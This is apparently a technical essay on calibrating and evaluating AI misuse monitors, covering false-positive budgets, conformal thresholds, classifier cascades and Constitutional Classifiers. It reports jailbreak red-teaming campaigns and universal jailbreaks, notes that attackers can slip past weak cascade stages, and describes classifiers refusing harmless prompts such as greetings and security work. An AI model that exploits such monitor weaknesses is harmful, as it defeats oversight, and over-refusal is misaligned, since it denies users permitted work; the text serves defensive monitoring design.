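Berlin's method also rescales all the classifier's scores so that each value corresponds to a false-positive rate. A rescaled score of 0.3 means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. In the running example, these correspond to raw scores of 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. A customer can then block requests at 0.5, raise an alert at 0.3 and only log requests that score lower. Berlin calls the rescaled scores calibrated, but they aren't probabilities of harm. An exchange with a rescaled score of 0.5 has only a 1.2% chance of being harmful.

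Some false-positive budgets depend on staffing. If the invented service has 50 reviewers who each spend five minutes on a flag, they can read 4,800 flags in an eight-hour day, which allows an FPR of about 0.044%.

### The price a budget puts on a miss

The likelihood-ratio rule showed that a budget of 0.1% is the best choice in the running example only if a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms. Other budgets imply very different prices:

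| Budget | Threshold | Harmless flagged per day | TPR | False alarms that one miss is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 500,000 | 91% | 6,500 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 100,000 | 75% | 840 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 10,000 | 46% | 85 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 1,000 | 24% | 13 |

An operator who cuts the budget from 1% to 0.01% after users complain is acting as if a miss had become 65 times less serious. Few people would say that helping someone build a biological weapon is only as bad as refusing 13 students. The smaller budget may still be justified if reviewers have no time to check more flags, or if other safeguards catch much of what this monitor misses. But if the operator can't name such a reason, the budget is probably too small.

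### How large the harmless sample must be

A threshold that flags exactly 0.1% of a sample will flag a slightly different share of new traffic. Suppose a threshold has a true FPR of p, and the operator tests it on n harmless exchanges. The number of false alarms will average np. Its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), which is almost exactly √(np) when p is small. About 95% of the time, the count will be within two standard deviations of the average, so the relative error r is at most

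r = 2√(np) / np = 2 / √(np)

Solving for n gives the rule that Berlin uses for planning:

n = 4 / (r² × p)

For a precision of plus or minus 50%, r is 0.5 and the rule becomes n = 16/p. The operator needs enough harmless exchanges to expect 16 false alarms, because two standard deviations are then 8, or half of 16.

| Budget | Sample for ±50% | Sample for ±25% | Sample for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
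| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 40 million |

In the running example, a sample of 16,000 and a budget of 0.1% would usually produce a true FPR between 0.05% and 0.15%. Within that range, the monitor would flag between 5,000 and 15,000 harmless exchanges a day, and its TPR would be between 39% and 51%. A sample of 1,000 is far too small, because the threshold would be the highest score in the sample and the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.3%.

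The estimate is also slightly biased, because a threshold set at the 100th-highest of 100,000 scores has a true FPR that averages 100/100,001, a little less than 100/100,000. Berlin corrects for this but finds that it hardly matters. At a budget of 0.1% with 50,000 harmless items, the correction changes the estimate by about 0.6%, while chance can change it by 28%.

Berlin tested the method on a public set of 284,807 credit card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. He fitted the rescaling on 59,706 legitimate payments and checked it on another 139,315. At a target FPR of 0.1%, the FPR on the new payments was 0.1005%, and the detector caught 83% of the fraud. At a target of 0.01%, the FPR was 0.0093%, but this result overstates the method's accuracy. Only about six of the payments used for fitting were above that threshold, so an error of 80% would not have been surprising, and the 13 false alarms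 among the new payments are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. Both groups were also random parts of the same dataset, which is the easiest kind of test.

Sometimes a monitor raises no false alarms at all in testing. This doesn't mean that its FPR is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n harmless exchanges is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

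p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An operator who sees no false alarms in 3,000 exchanges can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% with the same confidence would take 30,000 exchanges without a false alarm. These bounds also hold if the operator set the threshold just above the highest score in the sample.

These formulas assume that the exchanges are independent. A sample of 16,000 exchanges from 200 users contains less information than one from 16,000 users, because a person whose work looks suspicious will produce many high scores. Sampling one exchange per user avoids the problem.

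The TPR also has sampling error, which can be larger than the FPR's. With 100 harmful test exchanges and a true TPR of 46%, the measured TPR would usually fall between 36% and 56%. More test exchanges would narrow that range, but they wouldn't correct for differences between invented attacks and real ones.

### Harmful exchanges in the harmless sample

Operators rarely have thousands of exchanges confirmed to be harmless, so they usually use ordinary traffic and assume it contains almost no harm. Any harmful exchanges in it tend to score high, so they take up places at the top of the list and push the threshold up. The table shows the effect in the running example with a budget of 0.1% and a very large sample.

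| Harmful share of the sample | Threshold | True FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.10 | 0.095% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.06% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.29 | 0.0009% | 10% |

At the service's own base rate of one in 10,000, the effect is negligible. It becomes serious when the harmful share exceeds the budget. In the last row, harmful exchanges use up nearly all of the budget, and the monitor misses 90% of harm while flagging only about 90 harmless exchanges a day. The operator would see few complaints and might conclude that the monitor was working well.

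Fixing this takes little work because only the highest scores affect the threshold. In a sample of 16,000, a reviewer would have to read little more than the top 16 exchanges and remove the harmful ones. But reviewers can also mistakenly remove harmless exchanges that look dangerous, which lowers the threshold and makes the monitor exceed its false-positive budget in use.

A sample of traffic that an earlier monitor let through has the same flaw, because it is missing the harmless exchanges with the highest scores. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes this selection problem for email filters. Messages are "confirmed legitimate" through automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' reports, and none of these sources provides a random sample. The paper recommends matching the sample's mix of message types to that of the traffic.

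### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator may want a firm limit on false alarms instead of an estimate. Conformal methods provide one without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. Bista and colleagues use a standard version. For a new exchange, they count how many of the n harmless sample exchanges score at least as high, and calculate

p-value = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags the exchange if the p-value is at most the budget α. With a budget of 0.1% and a sample of 16,000, it flags an exchange if no more than 15 of the sample exchanges score at least as high.

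This works because a new harmless exchange that is no different from the 16,000 in the sample is equally likely to land in any position when all 16,001 scores are sorted. Its chance of landing in the top 16 is 16/16,001, just under 0.1%. Ties can only make a false alarm less likely, because the count includes every sample exchange with the same score as the new one.

This argument requires the new exchange and the sample to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but a sample from last month may not if harmless users are asking different questions this month.

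Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a related method called conformal risk control. In terms of scores that rise with harm, it chooses the lowest threshold t for which

n/(n + 1) × FPR̂(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here FPR̂(t) is the share of the harmless sample that threshold t would flag. If t flags k exchanges in the sample, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1), so for false alarms this rule matches the one based on p-values. With fewer than 999 harmless exchanges, even k = 0 would exceed a budget of 0.1%, so the monitor could not flag anything.

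The guarantee is only an average over all the samples an operator might have drawn. In the running example, about 47% of samples of 16,000 would give a threshold with a true FPR slightly above 0.1%, so the average may not reassure an operator who sets only one threshold.

The second method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* gives a stronger guarantee. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit U(t) that the true FPR will exceed with a probability of at most δ. It then chooses the lowest threshold with U(t) ≤ α, which ensures that

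P(true FPR ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 5% and an exact binomial limit, the monitor can flag at most 9 exchanges in the sample of 16,000, instead of 15. This lowers the typical TPR from 46% to 41%. With 160,000 exchanges, the limit is about 138 and the typical TPR rises to 45%, so a larger sample lets the monitor catch more harm at the same level of confidence.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on monitors that score a text as a model writes it and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. The false-alarm rate here is the share of safe texts or conversations that trigger an alarm at any point. In one test, the monitors checked solutions to mathematics problems for mistakes. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which solved 26%. In two other tests, the monitors checked for harmful replies.

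Both simple thresholds kept false alarms within their limits. A more complicated method, which weighs the whole history of scores, found more of the wrong solutions in the mathematics test, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through. One variant of the complicated method exceeded its false-alarm limit on the Mistral solutions when that limit was 5% or 10%.

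The share of harm caught depended mainly on the classifier. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies when Schirmer and colleagues used a classifier from earlier work on the same kind of data. They caught less than 80% with Llama Guard on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. In the mathematics test, replacing the specialised classifier with a low-compute signal from the Mistral model's own token probabilities cut the share of mistakes caught from over 90% to around 50%, at a false-alarm limit of about 30%. The false-alarm limits in these tests are far looser than would be acceptable for a misuse monitor, so the results provide little evidence about performance at 0.1%.

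An operator can use the same formulas to limit misses instead of false alarms, by applying them to a sample of harmful exchanges and choosing the highest threshold that meets the limit. In the running example, a 5% limit on misses would require a threshold of 1.36, and the monitor would flag about 880,000 harmless exchanges a day. The guarantee would hold only if future attacks resembled those in the sample, and that is a much stronger assumption to make about attackers than about ordinary users.

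### A kept budget and a poor detection rate

*ConformalGuard* shows that a limit on false alarms can reveal little about a monitor. Bista and colleagues tested three classifiers on about 40,000 emails, roughly half of them phishing or spam. One was BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, older general-purpose models that they only prompted to estimate the probability of phishing. The false-positive budget was 1%. They took the ordinary thresholds from a validation set and the conformal ones from 2,000 other legitimate emails.

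| Classifier | Distinct scores | FPR, ordinary | TPR, ordinary | FPR, conformal | TPR, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds stayed within the budget, but GPT-4o caught little more than half of the bad emails. It used only ten different scores, so the closest available FPRs on either side of 1% were 0.1% and 1.5%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference for either general-purpose model, because neither method can separate emails with the same score.

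Tied scores probably also explain why the ordinary threshold for Claude exceeded its false-positive budget by so much. If that threshold's true FPR was 4%, it should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, while a 1% budget allows 17. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. More likely, many emails shared the score at the 99% quantile, and the monitor flagged all of them. If so, an operator could have fixed most of the problem without any conformal method by counting the false alarms at each available score and choosing the lowest score that kept them within the budget.

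More varied scores helped more than a better threshold rule. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaged the results, which produced 105 different scores and a TPR of 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%. Flagging tied emails at random raised the TPR to 80.0%, at an FPR of 1.1%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on chance, which is awkward for an analyst who has to explain them. They advise rejecting a classifier if its TPR within the false-positive budget is unacceptable.

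The guarantee also covers only the average false-positive rate over all harmless traffic. If security work makes up 1% of harmless exchanges, a monitor could flag 10% of those exchanges, flag nothing else, and still meet a budget of 0.1%. If live traffic differs from the sample, even the average can exceed the budget.

### Users whom the monitors flagged by mistake

False alarms can fall unevenly across users, as developers found in 2026. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* cites Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 on the first turn, even after inputs like "Hello".

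A greeting can trigger a classifier that also reads other content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also cover memory, files and web search results. If Fable 5's checks worked the same way, an epidemiologist's files could have triggered them before he asked anything. The trade-press article *False Positives* reports that words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook" in project files could cause Fable 5 to block a request or switch models.

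The 5% figure is a flag rate, so it includes correct flags. But if harmful sessions are as rare as harmful exchanges in the running example, at least 99.8% of the flagged sessions would be harmless, and the FPR per session would be almost the same as the flag rate. The rate per exchange would be much lower, at about 0.26% for sessions of 20 exchanges with independent flags. A developer can therefore make the same monitor look strict or lenient by quoting a rate without saying whether it is per session or per exchange.

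Anthropic has at times knowingly accepted more false alarms. *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and says the company would keep refining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers now pass flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 5, a capable model that is less able to help with dangerous biology. Anthropic also says it is using signals of how trustworthy an account is, which could spare some users from repeated false alarms.

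OpenAI took a similar approach with its cybersecurity classifiers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned developers that the system might mistake legitimate security work for an attack and pass it to GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that could still be a large share of the requests from people who test software for weaknesses all day. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a separate route for these users, including an invitation-only programme that gives security researchers more permissive models. Treating known professionals separately lets a developer keep a low threshold for everyone else.

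### Which measure to compare classifiers by

An operator choosing between classifiers needs a measure to rank them, and the usual measures can disagree. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, a base rate or weights for the two kinds of error. It also uses every pair of harmful and harmless items, so it gives fairly stable results on small test sets. But most of those pairs don't involve scores near a strict threshold.

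Suppose one classifier scores 30% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one, but can't distinguish the rest from harmless exchanges. Its AUROC is only 0.65. A second classifier's scores form two bell curves, as in the running example, but close enough together to give an AUROC of 0.90. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first classifier catches 30% of harmful exchanges and the second only 10%.

The TPR at a fixed, low FPR measures the share of misuse the operator will catch within a given false-positive budget. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares it with other measures for detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Akinrele and Gowda trained the detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on several collections. The table gives results for a collection in which the 339 harmless prompts contained words typical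 of attacks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.81 | 0.92 | 23% |
| DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.73 | 0.88 | 35% |
| RoBERTa, another fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 0.83 | 11% |
| RoBERTa plus hand-written rules | 0.61 | 0.76 | 28% |
| Text-similarity model that passes unclear prompts to another model | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0% |

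Adding the rules to RoBERTa lowered its macro-F1 and AUROC but more than doubled the share of attacks it caught at the strict threshold. The last detector failed even on test prompts like those in its training data, where it had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught no attacks at an FPR of 1%.

Akinrele and Gowda think poor calibration is largely to blame, although they note that they didn't measure it. That explanation can't be right if calibration means rescaling the scores, because they read the TPR directly off the ROC curve, which stays the same when any increasing function is applied to the scores. The detector must have scored some harmless prompts at least as high as its highest-scoring attacks. It takes some of its scores from a second model, so the cause may be that the two models' scores aren't comparable.

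Measuring the TPR at a low FPR also requires a large harmless test set. The collection with the AUROC of 0.91 contained only 40 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allowed no false alarms, and one high-scoring harmless prompt could have reduced the TPR to zero. But the last detector also caught nothing at a 1% FPR on a collection with 1,993 harmless prompts, where it could have raised 19 false alarms, so its failure was not just bad luck.

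F1, which combines precision and TPR at one threshold, is a convenient single number when the test set has the same share of harm as real traffic and nobody has stated how serious each kind of error is. Misuse test sets rarely have the same share. In the running example, F1 on a balanced test set is highest at a threshold of about 1.45, which would flag 735,000 harmless exchanges a day. On the service's real traffic, F1 is highest at about 3.9, where the monitor catches only 18% of harm. Choosing a threshold by F1 ignores how bad a miss is in both cases.

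Net benefit, which medical researchers use to judge diagnostic tests, does take this into account. For a probability cut-off τ, it is

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × τ / (1 − τ)

The first part counts the harm caught, and the second subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad each is relative to a miss. With a threshold of 2.27, the monitor catches 768 harmful exchanges a day and raises 117,000 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, those false alarms are as bad as 117 misses, so the net benefit is 651 harmful exchanges a day, compared with 454 at a threshold of 3.09. The cost rule gives the same ranking, so this one is also only as reliable as the estimate of how bad a miss is.

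Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend a measure for people who can give only a range for that estimate. They start from the Brier score, which effectively averages the losses over every cut-off from 0 to 1. For a misuse monitor, most of those cut-offs are absurd. Their version counts only the cut-offs between two limits, a and b:

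bounded Brier score = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

Here, s is the classifier's probability, and y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. The function clip replaces values below a with a and values above b with b. The result is proportional to the average loss over the range, so lower is better.

The range of thresholds used to score models can reverse their ranking. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer. Doctors recommend a preventive drug when a patient's risk is above a threshold somewhere between 1.66% and 3%. One model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, but the best score when only thresholds in that range were counted, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

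Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated such classifiers reported accuracy, which is the right measure only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or log loss. Flores and colleagues reserve AUROC for cases where a resource such as reviewers' time limits how many items can be selected, and that limit isn't yet known. When it is known, they suggest precision among the items selected to fill it.

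The bounded Brier score needs care when the range of plausible cut-offs is wide. If a miss could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-offs run from about 0.0001 to 0.01. The score averages evenly over them, which puts 91% of the weight on cut-offs above 0.001, where a miss is treated as less than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A version based on log loss suits such a range better because it spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the cut-off.

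Both versions treat the classifier's scores as probabilities of harm and penalise scores that are wrong, so they suit monitors whose operators can check those probabilities against confirmed cases. When operators can't do this, the TPR at a fixed FPR is more practical. Developers can make it more informative by reporting it at several false-positive budgets, along with the number of harmless items used to calculate each figure.

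## Combining scores, stages and long conversations

Changing the scale of a score doesn't affect which exchanges a monitor flags, as long as each decision depends on that score alone and the threshold changes with the scale. The scale can matter when a monitor combines scores. Many large monitors do this by adding up the scores of several classifiers, passing exchanges from one classifier to another, or merging the scores of thousands of tokens into one.

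### Averages, log-odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose two classifiers score the same two exchanges, and the monitor ranks the exchanges by average score. A developer then sharpens both classifiers by squaring their odds (a = 2).

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Average | Average after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.523 |
| Exchange 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.550 |

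Each classifier still ranks the two exchanges as it did before, but the exchanges' average scores have switched order because sharpening raises the 0.90 only to 0.99 while lowering the 0.20 to 0.06. A monitor that could flag only one exchange would now flag the other one, and moving the threshold can't restore the original order.

Adding log-odds avoids this reversal. The sums are 0.81 for exchange 1 and 0.20 for exchange 2, and squaring the odds doubles both sums, so exchange 1 stays ahead. But this works only if the developer sharpens both classifiers equally. Sharpening classifier B alone doubles its weight in the sum, which changes the totals to −0.58 and 0.40 and puts exchange 2 ahead.

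The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows what the monitor should add. It applies to pairs of scores as well as to single ones, so the best rule flags the pairs with the highest likelihood ratios. Suppose the classifiers' errors are independent given the class, meaning that among harmless exchanges A's score is no help in predicting B's, and the same is true among harmful ones. The likelihood ratio of the pair is then the product of the two separate ratios, and its logarithm is their sum:

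ln LR(A and B) = ln LR(A) + ln LR(B)

Calibrated log-odds are almost the same thing, but they also include the base rate, so adding two of them counts it twice. In the running example, a raw score of 3.09 has a likelihood ratio of 118 and corresponds to a 1.2% probability of harm. If two independent classifiers of this quality both give 3.09, the combined ratio is about 13,900 and the probability is 58%. Adding the two calibrated log-odds without removing the extra base rate would give 0.014%. The ranking would not change, because the extra term is constant, but a cut-off taken from the cost rule would be badly wrong for the uncorrected sum.

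A second classifier helps less when its errors are correlated with the first's. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% when the monitor adds the scores of two classifiers like the one in the running example.

| Correlation within each class | d′ of the sum | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 53% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 46% |

Assuming independence when scores are correlated also makes the combined probability too high. With a correlation of 0.5, two scores of 3.09 mean a 5.5% probability of harm, but a developer who assumed independence would report 58%. The ranking is still right in this case, because the two classifiers are equally good and the true log-likelihood ratio is a fixed fraction of the sum. With three classifiers, two of them near-copies, adding all three scores counts the copied evidence twice, which makes the ranking worse too and lowers the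 TPR from 88% to 83%. A developer can correct for this by fitting the weights to labelled exchanges with logistic regression, which gives each near-copy less weight.

Simpler rules use only the classifiers' verdicts. If the monitor flags an exchange when either of two independent classifiers does, each classifier is limited to an FPR of 0.05%, and the TPR is 62%. If both must flag it, each can have an FPR of up to 3.2%, and the TPR is 76%. Both rules beat a single classifier's 46% but fall short of the 88% from summing the scores, because they ignore how far each score is from its threshold.

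### Cascades

Running two classifiers on everything is expensive, so many monitors use a cascade. A cheap first classifier screens all traffic and passes on, or escalates, whatever looks suspicious. A better classifier then decides about those exchanges alone. The monitor flags an exchange only if both stages do, so the rates multiply:

overall TPR = TPR of stage 1 × TPR of stage 2 on escalated harmful exchanges

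overall FPR = FPR of stage 1 × FPR of stage 2 on escalated harmless exchanges

The first threshold can therefore be low. In the running example, a first threshold of 1.60 escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges and 92% of harmful ones. If the overall FPR must be 0.05%, stage 2 may flag 0.05 / 5.5 = 0.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives. At that rate, an independent second classifier of the same quality catches 74% of the escalated harmful exchanges, for an overall TPR of 68%. One classifier alone would catch 39% at the same overall FPR. The overall TPR cannot exceed 92% with any second stage, because stage 2 never receives the other 8% of harmful exchanges.

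*Agentic Security* (2026) derives the same products and shows that, for independent stages, the likelihood ratios of their flags multiply too. The more the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes, the closer its likelihood ratio gets to 1, at which point it adds nothing. According to the paper, this tends to happen when both stages are the same model with different prompts. Some correlation is hard to avoid even with different models, because they often flag the same harmless questions. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's FPR on exchanges that the first stage has escalated, since an FPR measured on ordinary traffic will usually be too low.

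Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a formula for the computing cost:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. It leaves out harmful exchanges because they are too rare to change the total much. In the paper's illustrative figures, a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, and a large separate classifier uses 25%. Escalating 5.5% of traffic from the probe to the classifier would then use about 1.5% as much compute as the main model in total.

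In their tests on requests about biological weapons, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strong second stage alone. They attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors, which lets the weak first stage screen out many harmless exchanges that the strong one would have flagged. They caution that the gain may disappear against attackers, who only need to find requests that the weak stage classifies as safe.

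Some cascades escalate the exchanges with the most uncertain first-stage scores. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe that runs further, more compute-intensive calculations only if its probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. The scale of the scores therefore directly affects which exchanges get those calculations. With τ = 0.1, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, but if the odds are squared, the same band covers only original probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75.

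A band around 0.5 also suits balanced data much better than real traffic. In the running example, only about 200 of the day's 1,000 harmful exchanges have a true probability of harm above 0.1, so the cascade would clear the other 800 without further review. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead escalates a fixed share of texts around the median score. This makes sense if about half the texts belong to each class, but in the running example the middle 5.5% of traffic would contain fewer than one harmful exchange a day.

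The first classifier's uncertainty is only a rough guide to where a stronger classifier will help, since the stronger one may find the same exchanges just as hard. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a separate probe to predict how much the stronger classifier's score would improve on the first classifier's. It sets the escalation threshold on held-out data, with a statistical guarantee on either cost or safety. On four safety datasets, this method beat escalation by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets. The probe also found exchanges worth escalating within groups where the stronger classifier did worse on average.

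### Two thresholds for allow, review and block

An operator who can review exchanges before deciding needs two thresholds. Let R be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviews are always right. By the same reasoning as in the cost rule, reviewing an exchange with a calibrated probability of harm p is cheaper than allowing it when

p > R / C_FN

and cheaper than blocking when

p < 1 − R / C_FP

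The monitor should send an exchange to review when its estimated probability of misuse falls between two thresholds. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and a review is a tenth as bad as one false alarm, the thresholds are 0.0001 and 0.9, or 1.50 and 5.30 in raw scores. Measured in false alarms, the daily loss falls from 349,000 with the best single threshold to about 134,000 with both. Half of that remaining loss comes from the 668,000 reviews of harmless exchanges. Only an automated reviewer could handle that many.

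When the burden of a review is about equal to the harm of a false alarm, the range between the thresholds disappears. Five minutes of a reviewer's time may well outweigh the harm of one needless refusal, so human review is easier to justify for actions such as closing an account, where a mistake does more damage.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these move the upper threshold much further than the lower one. Let m be the share of harmful exchanges a reviewer misses and f the share of harmless ones the reviewer wrongly blocks. Adding the costs of these errors to R gives the new thresholds:

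lower = (R + f × C_FP) / ((1 − m) × C_FN + f × C_FP)

upper = ((1 − f) × C_FP − R) / ((1 − f) × C_FP + m × C_FN)

With m = 10% and f = 1%, the lower threshold rises only from 0.0001 to 0.00012, but the upper one falls from 0.9 to 0.009. An operator who thinks a miss is that serious should block an exchange with a 1% probability of harm instead of sending it to review, because the reviewer would let through one in ten harmful exchanges, and that risk is worse than a needless refusal.

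### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma and colleagues, has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and either can stop an exchange. False alarms from the two add up, so Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while the whole system stayed within limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the limit for multi-turn queries was an increase of 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.

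The resulting system blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 23.7% to computing costs. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement of the system that this increase was not statistically significant.

The best-known test of the approach used a much stricter version. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on every question. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result shows little about a threshold that a company could use. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight forbidden questions.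 Four participants obtained detailed answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, combines scores as well as stages. A linear probe runs throughout every exchange. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system runs a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the reply together with the request. The final score is a weighted sum of the two log-odds (logits):

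final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a month-long shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly 0.9% of escalated exchanges were flagged.

The probe helps partly because it makes different mistakes from the separate classifier. On jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with that classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the test data, which inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well. Correlations on attacks don't show how often the probe and the classifier raise the same false alarms, which affects whether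 the combination stays within a limit on refusals.

Weights like these apply only to particular versions of the classifiers. If a new probe produced log-odds twice as large, its share of the weight would rise from 55% to 71%, even if it ranked every exchange in the same order as the old one.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They measured each design's compute relative to their own version of the older system. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

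| Design | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then weighted sum | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Using a probe as the first stage saves a lot of compute. In the cascade without a probe, the first stage was a small language model that had to process everything, and it used about 77% of the compute. The probe does the same job with almost none. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

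The new design accounts for a reduction in refusals of about a third, from 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design to 0.05%. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction because it compares 0.05% with the original 0.38%. Those two figures also measure different things, since 0.38% was the increase over an unguarded model in a small sample and 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the classifiers flagged.

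The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The system also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on one discovery. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak that gave full detail against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools. New attackers can therefore overturn a negative result like this even if the system stays the same.

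### From messages to a whole conversation

A monitor that scores every message or token has to combine many scores into one decision. Using the maximum means flagging a conversation as soon as any message crosses the threshold. Applying the same increasing function to every message's score doesn't change how conversations rank by maximum, because each conversation's highest score stays its highest, but it can change how they rank by mean. If the two pairs of scores at the start of this section came from two conversations of two messages each, sharpening would reverse their ranking by mean, but the conversation with a maximum of 0.90 would still rank above the one with a maximum of 0.55.

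The price of a maximum is that every message is another chance of a false alarm. If each of n harmless messages independently has a probability q of triggering a flag, the probability for the conversation is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Messages from one person usually resemble each other, so the real figure would often be lower, but an operator can't assume it is anywhere near 0.1%.

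The operator would have to raise the threshold in the running example from 3.09 to about 4.26 to bring the rate for such a conversation back to 0.1%. Whether the maximum is still worth using depends on how the harm is spread across the conversation. The table compares the maximum with the mean for conversations of 100 independent messages, at an FPR of 0.1% per conversation.

| Harmful conversation | TPR of the maximum | TPR of the mean |
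|---|---|---|
| One message scores 3 higher on average, the rest are ordinary | 10% | 0.3% |
| Every message scores 0.3 higher on average | 0.4% | 46% |

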